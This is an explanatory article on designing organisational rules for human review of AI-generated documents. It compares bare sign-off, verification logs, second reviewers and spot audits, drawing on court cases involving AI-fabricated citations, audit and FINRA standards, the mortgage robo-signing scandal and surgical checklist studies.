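# How to design AI review rules: verification logs, second reviewers and spot audits compared with sign-off

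## What an AI review rule asks for

An AI review rule is an organisation's requirement that a person check the output of an AI system before anyone uses or releases it. Courts, law firms, companies and government departments have such rules because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can invent facts and sources. Readers can't spot these errors from the writing alone, because the text is fluent either way. The rules differ mainly in the proof they require. Many accept a signature, while others require a written record of the check, a second reader, or a later inspection of some of the finished work.

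In July 2025 the chambers of Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, released a temporary restraining order against a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports the errors that an appeal court later listed. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the statute four phrases that its text does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

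Wingate (2025) explained the errors in a letter of 21 October to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, after Senator Charles Grassley had asked about them. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case docket. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify, but this draft went onto the docket without that review. Wingate wrote that a second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before the judge receives it, and that the final draft must include a printout of every cited case, taken from the commercial legal database Westlaw.

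The episode shows that a draft could leave the chambers unreviewed without anyone noticing. It doesn't show how well the existing review finds errors, because the order bypassed that review. Printouts guard against unreviewed drafts better than a second clerk's reading does, because a draft with no cases attached is visibly unfinished, while a second reading leaves no trace unless somebody records it. Neither measure controls docketing, which is the step that went wrong.

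The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, and the court replaced its order with a corrected one. Robinson reports that in October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit found that the corrected order still cited a case that does not exist. The appeals court vacated the judge's later injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Wingate's letter gives no start date for the new measures, so the remaining citation is not evidence that they failed. More probably, the chambers fixed only the errors others had complained about. Grassley (2025), writing to Wingate, listed the known errors as wrong parties, misquoted statute, unsupported facts and absent declarants, but did not mention a nonexistent case.

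A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). His law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented in the brief. A review covers only one version of a text, so a rule needs to require a new check of any later changes.

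Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had withdrawn a faulty opinion in the same month as Wingate but chose a different remedy. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and that this draft too had reached the docket without his chambers' standard multi-level review. Staff already knew by word of mouth that he banned generative AI in research and drafting, but the intern broke the ban without telling anyone. Neals put the ban in writing and said he had further enhanced the review process, without describing how.

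Wingate's measures cover every draft, regardless of who or what wrote it. A rule that applies only to work declared as AI-assisted fails whenever the declaration is missing, and the federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 only recommends that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

### Four designs

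Bare sign-off is a signature, tick or declaration that a review took place, with no record of what the reviewer checked. A signature alone doesn't show whether the signer read the document. Florida's 2026 change to its court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, requires a declaration in each filing that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sign-off did not help in the two judges' cases, where both men signed the final rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that two lawyers in a dispute over legal fees in Aberdeen, Mississippi, admitted signing filings electronically without reviewing them, and that the judge wrote of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

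In a verification log, the reviewer records each item checked, the source used, the result, the reviewer's name and the time, all during the check. Wingate's printouts are only a partial log because they show that somebody retrieved each case but do not record whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

Four-eyes review, which banks call maker-checker or dual control, requires a second person to check or approve the work before release. The second law clerk in Wingate's chambers fills this role. How much a second reader adds depends on whether they see the first reader's result while doing their own check.

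A spot audit re-checks a random sample of finished work. Neither judge announced one. In both cases the defendants' lawyers did something similar, because they had every reason to read the ruling closely, and they found the errors within weeks. Most organisations have no such adversary. The people who receive a faulty consultancy report or benefits letter may never look up a source, and in that case the organisation learns of its errors only if it searches for them.

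An organisation can combine these designs, as Wingate did with two of them. Logs and second readers are used before release. Audits come afterwards, so they can prevent errors only if people learn from the findings or take more care because they might be audited.

### The errors a reviewer has to find

The quickest check on AI output is an existence check, which means searching for the cited source to see whether it is real. It targets invented sources, the best-known fault. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill AI, 2026). Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists fabricated citations as the top-ranked error type up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. However, the ranking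 reflects what courts catch, and a judge can catch an invented case with a search, while somebody has to read a real case to find that it was misused.

A check that confirms only that the cited volume and page exist can miss even an invented source. In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan looked up a government citation to "Taylor v. Hott" and found that the page reference led to a real opinion with a different name, about commercial arbitration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reprints her order.

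Academic references go wrong in the same way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Ansari's hand count of 100 fabricated references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were total fabrications, 27 had some corrupted details, and 4 had hijacked identifiers. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) also found fabricated references in which each field looks correct by itself but the combination matches no real publication. An existence check therefore has to match author, title and reference against one another.

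A source can pass a check that it exists and still not support the claim. In his letter to Judge Neals, Grassley (2025) set out that the judge's opinion said courts had denied motions to dismiss in several cited cases when they had granted them. Those cases exist, so a reader finds the error only by opening them and looking for the outcome. The error is serious because it turns a precedent against a party into a precedent for it.

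Altered quotations also get through review. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases for Mata v. Avianca, an early and much-cited New York case from 2023. Some later entries, including filings in Washington State and Alabama, contain only false quotations. When an alteration is small enough to read naturally, the only way to catch it is to compare the wording with the original.

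Wrong figures are similar to altered quotations. The statistic is attributed to a real report, but the report gives a different number, or gives the same number for a different year. A figure can also have no source at all. Wingate's first order stated that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes, but the appeal court found no evidence for this in the record.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by working through a draft, because a reviewer who checks its citations one at a time won't come across a case it left out. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the question the document answers and ask what a complete answer would contain. Checking citations one at a time can also miss the later history of a case the draft does cite. Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's categories include outdated authority. A search in CourtListener, a free database of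 US court opinions, will confirm that an overruled decision exists, but it doesn't show whether the decision is still good law.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how hard these errors are for AI systems with access to legal databases to find. The test used 1,300 short legal texts, mostly excerpts from real briefs with known errors inserted. All but the weakest system found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, a model from August 2025 and the most thorough searcher of the group, found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. Weaker systems found about half of the altered quotations and misrepresentations. These results are for software, and newer models may do better.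 Still, GPT-5 spent more of its effort than the others reading opinions it had already retrieved, an advantage that human reviewers also give up if they stop at the search result.

### Three questions for any design

A first test of a review rule is whether someone could produce the evidence it requires without doing the check. A signature makes this kind of box-ticking easy. The answer can vary with the type of error. For invented sources, Wingate's printouts come close to being the check itself, because nobody can print a nonexistent case from Westlaw. They prove very little about whether a quotation has been altered, because a clerk can print forty pages without reading them.

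It also matters whether the design changes how much people check. Paperwork may improve while reviewers read no more than before. Conversely, an audit announced in advance might make reviewers more careful, even though it creates no record at the time of review. Documents alone cannot show whether checking has changed, so somebody has to measure what reviewers do.

Another measure is the working time a design takes per error it stops. Time per document is easier to calculate but misleading, since a form that takes only one minute still wastes time if it stops no errors. Time is a real constraint. Liu and colleagues point to several US cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked AI-generated citations because they lacked time.

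### A running example

This worked example compares the designs in a hypothetical organisation that releases AI-assisted documents with citations. Every number in the table is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 |
| Documents per reviewer per month | 20 |
| Citations per document | 20 |
| Defective citations | 1 in 100 |
| Time for a real check of one document | 45 minutes |
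| Share of defects that a real check finds | 80% |
| Share of documents really checked under bare sign-off | 50% |

A citation is defective here if it is invented, does not support its claim, or gives a wrong quotation or figure. The count excludes omissions because they are not tied to any citation.

Of the assumptions, the defect rate has the most closely related evidence. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. The share with a nonexistent case or a mismatched name was lowest, at 1.23%, for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Both figures exclude misquotations and misrepresented cases. The assumed rate of one in 100 is therefore low for raw chatbot output in law, though it may suit drafts that a competent author has already tidied. At 6.57%, the organisation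 would face about 263 defects a month.

Forty-five minutes for 20 citations allows two and a quarter minutes each. That is enough time to open a source and find a passage but not to read a judgment, so the 80% may overstate how well reviewers perform. The 50% is a guess about behaviour, and readers who know their own organisation can replace it with their own estimate.

On these assumptions, the organisation releases 200 documents a month with 4,000 citations, of which 40 are defective. If the defects fall at random, about 36 documents contain at least one. About four times in five, therefore, a reviewer who signs without reading will approve a document with no defective citations, which makes the habit easy to keep.

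Under bare sign-off, the reviewers actually check 100 documents, which takes 75 hours. Those documents contain 20 of the 40 errors, and the reviewers find 16, or one for about every 4.7 hours of work. The other 24 are escaped errors, meaning errors still present at release. The reviewers missed 4 of these in documents they checked, and the other 20 were in documents nobody checked. Checking every document would take 150 hours and catch 32 errors, and 8 would still escape.

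## What a signature alone achieves

A signature takes almost no time. In the running example, 200 signatures at ten seconds each take about 33 minutes a month, while a real check of every document takes 150 hours. The signature records who was responsible for each document, so nobody has to work that out when an error surfaces.

In US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A judge can therefore penalise the signer for citing an invented case without establishing who typed the prompt. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) lists fines, referrals to the bar, struck filings and rulings that end the case among the penalties that courts have imposed for misuse of AI.

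### Certificates in court filings

If a signature already carries this duty, a separate declaration about AI may add little. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered one in late 2023. Under its draft rule, quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), lawyers would certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy and approved it. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the rule largely redundant and warned of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the certificate itself.

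The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in June 2024. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers that existing rules already require them to check filings carefully for truthfulness and accuracy, and that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. The court cited an appellate rule because Rule 11 governs the trial courts, but the reasoning is the same. Its argument about duties is sound, because the certificate would have created no new one, but it doesn't settle whether a specific declaration would have prompted more lawyers to check.

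Ontario, by contrast, amended its civil procedure rules in 2024 to require every factum (a party's written argument) to include a signed statement that the signer "is satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited". According to Osler's *Artificial advocacy*, the requirement also covers expert reports and applies whether or not anyone used AI. This avoids the weakness of the Fifth Circuit's draft, under which a lawyer who denied using AI did not have to certify any review.

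However, the Ontario certificate is aimed at invented cases and barely covers altered quotations or misrepresented rulings. The rule presumes that an authority is authentic if it appears on a court or government website, in a commercial publisher's reports or on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. A lawyer who finds a case on CanLII can therefore arguably sign in good faith without opening it.

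Two Ontario decisions from early 2026 involved those errors. In *RSR Road Surface Recycling v Bonnechere Excavating et al* (Hooper, 2026), a construction dispute, opposing counsel could not find a quotation in the case cited for it. During a short recess, the judge read another of the cited cases and found that it did not match the principles attributed to it. The lawyer then admitted that he had used AI and had confirmed that the cases existed, but had not read them. His factum had no certificate and no links to specific passages. Hooper found that he had left these out deliberately because he could not certify the authorities or locate the paragraphs to link to. She disregarded the factum and reserved the right to consider the misuse when setting costs.

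In the second decision, *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc*, Myers (2026) found that seven paragraphs of the factum attributed false quotations to real, correctly cited cases. This factum also lacked the certificate. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness, an explanation the judge said he could not understand. Myers made no finding on AI use and referred the decision to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers.

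The missing certificate gave Myers a precise question to put to the lawyer, and it helped Hooper conclude that the lawyer in her case had knowingly left something out. But the requirement stopped neither filing. In both cases the other side raised the false quotations first, and by then Myers had already decided the motion. Somebody could have noticed that the certificate was missing on the day of filing, without any legal research.

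An organisation can prevent missing signatures by refusing to release a document until it is signed. But people who would have left the line blank will then probably sign it, and the organisation will lose the warning that a blank line gives.

Ontario's rule also requires each citation to give the relevant paragraph or page, which is harder to do without reading the case, because an invented quotation appears in no paragraph. Myers noted that the citations in *Kapahi* had no paragraph numbers. But the requirement still depends on someone looking up the reference. Mondaq's *Lawyer Receives 6-Month Suspension For Misuse Of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in another Ontario case, *Ko v. Li*, the lawyer's factum contained hyperlinks to four cases, three of which did not exist. In the fourth, the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed.

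That factum had no certificate either, according to Mondaq's *Lawyer Escapes Contempt Consequences After Using AI Generated Case Law*. The lawyer had told the judge that a law student prepared the document, then admitted to investigators that she had written it with ChatGPT. In July 2026 a disciplinary tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay CA$10,000 in costs, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026). The sanctions did not depend on a certificate. Because all three lawyers left the certificate out, these cases don't show whether people who sign one check more carefully.

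Counts of court cases can't show it either. Charlotin's total is 2,184 decisions, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many invented citations passed unnoticed. A Canadian study described in Western Standard's *Tax Court judge slams AI-generated fake case law in CRA dispute* has the same limit. Its researchers found 132 cases over two years, 24 of them involving lawyers, and called the total "a conservative floor" because they could count only the fabrications that a judge detected and mentioned. Ontario had the most cases of any province despite its certificate, but it is also the most populous, so the ranking is weak evidence against the rule. A fair test would compare false citations per filing before and after the certificate came in.

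### What auditors examine instead

Financial auditors have long dealt with signed reviews. Many companies rely on management reviews, in which a manager compares the recorded figures with a budget or last year's results and looks into large differences. The auditor has to judge whether such a review would catch a serious error. Staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), wrote in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying that a review was signed off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

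The staff told auditors to look at how precise the review is and who performs it. The table shows four of their points and how each would apply to a review of AI-drafted citations.

| Point to examine | In a financial review | In a citation review |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Is the review meant to detect misstatements, or only to explain differences? | Is the reviewer looking for unsupported claims, or only for nonexistent sources? |
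| Level of detail | Does the manager compare figures by branch or product, or only company totals? | Does the reviewer check each citation, or read the document as a whole? |
| Threshold for investigating | How large must a difference be before the manager follows it up? | Which mismatches must the reviewer resolve before release? |
| Competence and authority | Can the manager recognise an error and have it corrected? | Can the reviewer understand the source and stop the release? |

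These questions concern the design of the review, but auditors must also find out whether people carry it out. In the alert's example, a company has four branches, and each branch controller compares monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year and investigates differences above a set threshold. For selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the results with the controller's. The auditor also attends some of the meetings where the controllers explain the differences to the chief financial officer, or reads summaries of those meetings.

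Someone can repeat a review only if the reviewer's materials still exist. To repeat a citation check, they need to know which version of the document the reviewer read and which sources the reviewer opened, and a signature doesn't record either.

The PCAOB staff also warned that an auditor may not conclude that a control works merely because other tests found no errors in the accounts. Likewise, a manager cannot infer from a lack of complaints that the review of AI-assisted documents works.

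The alert is non-binding staff guidance. Its statement about sign-off is a professional judgement based on inspections rather than an experiment. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the regulator's report on its 2010 inspections, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Inspectors frequently cited insufficient testing of management reviews, among other failings.

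### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

A well-resourced organisation can have far more than a signature in place and still be unable to show what its reviewers did. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented another party, found false citations in the motion and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell.

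Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible, learned of the problem on the evening of 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later. His letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), lists corrections to the motion and to other documents in the case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* put the total at roughly 40 errors, including wrong page references, wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Some of the errors were ordinary human mistakes.

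The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and tracked who had finished them. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich did not suggest that anyone had skipped the training, so the lawyers probably completed it and it did not prevent the errors.

The firm's office manual also required lawyers to independently check every answer, citation and other piece of work they received from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the AI policies in preparing this motion. That failure shows little about how well such a check finds errors, because apparently nobody did it properly.

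The citation review is more informative. The firm had a general process for checking legal citations, separate from its AI policy, and Dietderich wrote that this process had missed both the AI errors and others that seemed to come from manual work. By his account, the review did take place. He did not say who carried it out, how long they had, or whether they opened the cases.

Without those details, there are two possible explanations, each with a different remedy. The reviewer may have opened every case and overlooked a false quotation, which calls for more time or a better method. Or the reviewer may have glanced down the list and approved it, which calls for a rule requiring evidence that the citations were compared with the cases. The firm could show who had completed its training, but the letter contains no record of who had checked which citation.

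Personal responsibility worked well once the errors were discovered. Within two days of hearing about them, Dietderich accepted blame, listed the errors, apologised to opposing counsel and filed a corrected motion. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found further mistakes, which it did not attribute to AI. A named signer has a strong reason to repair the damage quickly, but in this case the repair began a week after the court had received the motion.

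### The mortgage affidavits of 2010

Banks had faced the same problem on a much larger scale. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home through the courts must submit an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts of the debt. After the 2008 financial crisis, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At that rate, he had about one minute for each document, even if he did nothing else at work.

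He also testified that he did not check whether the exhibits were attached, and that he did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated otherwise. The practice became known as robo-signing. His affidavits looked the same as properly prepared ones, and the practice was discovered because lawyers for homeowners questioned him under oath. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders halted foreclosures soon afterwards.

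US bank regulators then examined a sample of foreclosure files at 14 mortgage companies. Their 2011 report, *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, confirmed that staff had signed affidavits without personal knowledge of the facts. It also found that the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. Most of the companies had therefore been right about the central fact, that the borrowers had defaulted, which helps to explain why the practice lasted.

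The signatures did support sanctions. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering robo-signing and other abuses. Its terms required that signers have reasonable time to verify what they sign, and barred volume-based pay that encouraged haste. An employer that asks for 10,000 signatures a month has effectively decided that nobody will read the documents, whatever the signers declare. The same problem arises with AI output, because staff can produce it much faster than they can check it.

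### Experiments on reviewing and signing

Court cases and scandals come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a responsible professional misses an AI error. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) measured this in a simulation. Twenty practising primary care doctors answered messages from fictional patients and were given replies that an AI system had supposedly drafted. They could edit each draft, send it as it was, or write their own reply. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

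On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The doctors knew how to spot a clinical mistake and were answerable for what they sent, the two conditions that sign-off alone relies on.

The study was small, and the patients were not real. No group worked under a stricter review rule, so the study can't show what a log or a second reader would have added. An unedited draft also doesn't prove that the doctor failed to read it. Still, the doctors caught about a third of the defects, and the running example assumes that bare sign-off catches 40%. The tasks differ, but the example's assumptions about sign-off don't look too harsh.

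Some organisations try to make signatures more effective by moving the declaration to the top of the form, so that people promise to be honest before they fill it in. The idea comes from a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, who reported that people who signed first answered more honestly than people who signed at the end. Several government agencies adopted the practice.

Kristal and colleagues (2020) tested the 2012 paper's claim that signing first makes people more honest. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* reports five new experiments with 4,559 participants and a repeat of one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of them. All five people who wrote the 2012 paper took part in this work. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that the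 data in its field experiment, on mileage reported to a car insurer, had been fabricated.

These experiments compared two positions for a signature, and the participants were reporting facts about themselves, so the results do not prove that signing has no effect on reviewers. They do remove the best-known evidence that moving the signature line helps, and anyone drafting a review form should not expect its position to matter.

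### The legal test of meaningful involvement

For some uses of AI, a token review can also fail a legal test. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. European data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making that an employee's approval does not count as human involvement if the employee routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result.

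To count, the review must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, not only the system's recommendation. The regulators also advise organisations to record how far a human is involved and at what stage, as part of the impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk processing.

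The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, and be able to go against it.

These rules protect people an organisation makes decisions about, so they do not cover most legal briefs or consultancy reports. But their requirements overlap with what the PCAOB staff asked auditors to examine, particularly the reviewer's competence and authority. A signature establishes neither, so an organisation that has to defend its decisions would need other evidence, such as how often reviewers depart from the system's recommendation and what information they had when they did.

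## How to design a verification log

A verification log can supply some of that evidence, but a badly designed one provides no more than a signature does. If the log has 20 rows and a column headed "verified", a reviewer can fill it in within a minute without opening any of the sources.

A log discourages box-ticking to the extent that its entries are by-products of checking and hard to invent. Ticking a box takes the same effort whether or not someone has checked a quotation, but copying the original passage into the log is easier for someone who has. They already have the judgment open at the right page, so copying takes a few seconds. Someone who hasn't opened the judgment must first find the passage, and by then has done much of the check.

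### One citation in two forms

A citation from *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, can serve as an example. In 2025 lawyers from the firm Butler Snow filed two motions in the case that together contained five faulty citations. One motion cited *United States v. Baker*, a 2013 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, as "confirming broad discovery rights under Rules 26 and 30". Discovery is the stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The Eleventh Circuit did decide a case by that name in 2013, but it was a criminal appeal about a sentencing enhancement. The volume and page number in the motion belonged to a different case, which did not discuss discovery either.

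In a log that only records ticks, the entry would read "*United States v. Baker*: verified", followed by the reviewer's initials. A search for the name, court and year finds a match, so a reviewer could make this entry in good faith. The table shows a fuller entry for the same citation. The case details are real, but the reviewer, time, draft number and correction are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
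|---|---|
| Location | Motion, draft 3, page 2 |
| Claim in the draft | *Baker* confirms broad discovery rights under Rules 26 and 30 |
| Source opened | *United States v. Baker*, 529 F. App'x 987 (11th Cir. 2013), with link |
| Passage that supports the claim | None. The opinion concerns a sentencing enhancement |
| Discrepancy | Case does not support the claim. Draft also gives the wrong volume (539) and page (937) |
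| Correction | Citation deleted. Sentence now cites the text of Rule 26 (see row 8) |
| Checker and time | J. Smith, 12 May, 10.42 |

The passage field matters most. To mark *Baker* as supported, a reviewer has to enter a quotation from the opinion, which contains nothing suitable. The reviewer then has to report the problem or make up a quotation, which is much harder to explain as an oversight than a careless tick.

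The correction field matters because AI tools can introduce new errors when used to fix old ones, as happened to the Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to repair his quotations. In the example, the replacement citation gets its own row, and the draft number shows which version the reviewer read.

Inventing an entry has become easier, however, because a reviewer can paste the draft into a chatbot and ask it to complete the log, and the result will look like careful work. Entries should therefore also be easy to disprove. If the log quotes the source exactly and links to it, a simple text search will expose an invented passage. To catch a genuine passage that has nothing to do with the claim, somebody has to read the two together, which is quick if the log puts them side by side.

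The log needs a separate entry for omissions, where the reviewer records the question the document answers, where they searched for missing or more recent sources, and what they found. This entry is easier to fake than the others because a search that finds nothing leaves the reviewer little to copy into the log. Saving the search terms and the list of results makes faking it harder.

### What brokers and auditors have to record

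US brokerage firms must review their employees' correspondence for signs of misconduct, and their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), prescribes what the record of each review must contain. Smarsh, a company that sells archiving software, lists four required items in its summary, *FINRA Rule 3110.07*: the reviewer's identity, the communication reviewed, the date, and the action the firm took on any significant regulatory issue. Under the rule, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The rule is one of a set of supervision rules that took effect on 1 December 2014, according to FINRA's *Consolidated Supervision Rules*.

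The warning about opened messages is needed because email software can easily record who opened what and when, and that record could be used as evidence of review. But the four items don't fully prevent this. If a message raises no issue, there is no action to record, so the entry contains only a name, a message and a date, and looks the same whether the reviewer read the message carefully or just clicked on it. A log for AI output avoids this problem if it requires reviewers to record the supporting passage even when they find nothing wrong.

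Auditors must meet a stricter test. Under PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, the file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, their timing and extent, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also clearly show that the work "was in fact performed", who did it, who reviewed it and when the review took place. The international standard, ISA 230, is very similar.

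Before adopting a log, an organisation can test it by asking a colleague who knows the subject but hasn't seen the document to repeat the checks in a few completed entries. A colleague given the full *Baker* entry can open the same opinion and confirm the result within minutes, but one given only the tick would have to start the check from the beginning.

Audit standards also set a deadline for completing the file. The PCAOB has cut its limit from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024), counted from the release of the audit report. One reason was to reduce the opportunity for improper alteration, according to Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. Hanzo, which sells archiving software, says the shorter limit already applies to most audits of companies whose financial year is the calendar year. Auditors of US companies outside the PCAOB's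 remit have 60 days, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software. Under the PCAOB standard, anyone who adds a document after the deadline must record when they added it and why.

Detailed records are no protection if the people under examination can rewrite them unnoticed. Deloitte's Brazilian firm had detailed files, but in December 2016 the PCAOB fined it $8 million after finding that it had issued false audit reports and that partners and staff had altered working papers to mislead inspectors and given false testimony.

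A log for AI output should close much sooner than an audit file. The review has to come before release, so the log should be complete and its entries locked at release. A reviewer who remembers something later can add a dated note with a reason. Someone other than the reviewer should control the version history.

### Ticked forms in operating theatres

Researchers have watched operations and compared what surgical teams did with what was ticked on their checklists, which gives direct evidence of how far a log of ticks can differ from practice. Many hospitals use a safety checklist from the World Health Organization or a version of it. Before the first incision, for example, the team should confirm aloud who the patient is and which operation they are about to perform.

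In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children. The hospital's own data showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist done before the incision, but the observers saw teams carry out an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team completed all of them.

Hospitals in Colorado also reported that the checklist was standard practice, although a statewide survey suggested that its use was inconsistent. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained staff made 854 observations at ten hospitals. Compliance was again poor and differed between surgical specialties.

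Forms can also go missing or stay half empty. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* covers 289 operations in the eight months after the checklist was introduced. The researchers found 187 forms, of which only 40 had an entry for every item. Use peaked soon after the training, at 89% of operations in May 2012, and fell to 18% by November. These monthly figures are somewhat too low because the researchers left out 46 undated forms. A log that stamps the date automatically would avoid that problem.

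The decline in paperwork was a useful warning in Ethiopia, but high completion rates can be more misleading. From 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report their use of the surgical checklist, and they reported almost perfect compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared patients at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The death rate within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, and complications hardly changed.

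The Ontario result may mean that the checklist doesn't help much, at least in hospitals that were already fairly safe. Or the checklist may help, but many teams filled in the form without going through the items. The study included no observation of the operations, so its results can't show which explanation is right. An organisation that introduces a verification log and sees no fall in errors won't know why either, unless it finds out what its reviewers are doing.

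The surgical studies are a good guide to how well a log of ticks works, but a log with copied passages would probably work better than they suggest. Surgical teams confirm their checks aloud, so the form records only a tick. A citation check uses written sources, which the reviewer can copy from and anyone can look up later.

### Every item or only the risky ones

Full entries take time, so organisations are tempted to require them only for risky items. Under FINRA's rules, a senior supervisor must review all of a firm's securities transactions, and the review must be "evidenced in writing". For much of their correspondence, firms may instead choose what to review based on risk. According to Smarsh, a firm that doesn't review all correspondence before use must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and follow up to make sure they comply. FINRA acknowledged that two commenters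 in its consultation on the rules objected that this flexibility would weaken supervision.

In the running example, a log of every citation contains 4,000 entries a month. If checks find 80% of defects, checking every citation catches 32 of the 40 defects. Suppose instead that reviewers check and log only the quarter of citations they consider riskiest. If the defects are spread evenly, that quarter contains 10 of them, and the reviewers catch 8. If the reviewers choose well and the quarter contains half of the defects, they catch 16.

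Reviewers can predict which errors would do the most damage more easily than they can guess which citations are false. A wrong figure in the summary, for example, does more damage than a wrong page number in a background note. A reasonable compromise is to check every item but record more detail for those where an error would matter most. Quotations, figures and claims on which the conclusion depends get the full set of fields. For the rest, the source, page and result are enough. The rule should define these categories, because a reviewer in a hurry will otherwise classify very few items as risky.

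### Fields, free text and timing

People leave out less when a form asks for each item separately. *A Systematic Review of the Use of Surgical Checklists in Transurethral Resection* describes a study in which a checklist raised the average number of items in reports on bladder tumour operations from 4.8 to 8 out of 10. The share of reports with all ten items rose from 0.5% to 27%, so almost three-quarters were still incomplete. These figures cover only what surgeons wrote down and are not evidence that they operated any differently.

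In a log of citation checks, separate fields work well for the source, the link, the passage and the result. The reviewer should describe any discrepancy in their own words, because discrepancies vary too much for a menu. The form shouldn't default to "no discrepancy", because leaving a default in place takes even less effort than ticking a box.

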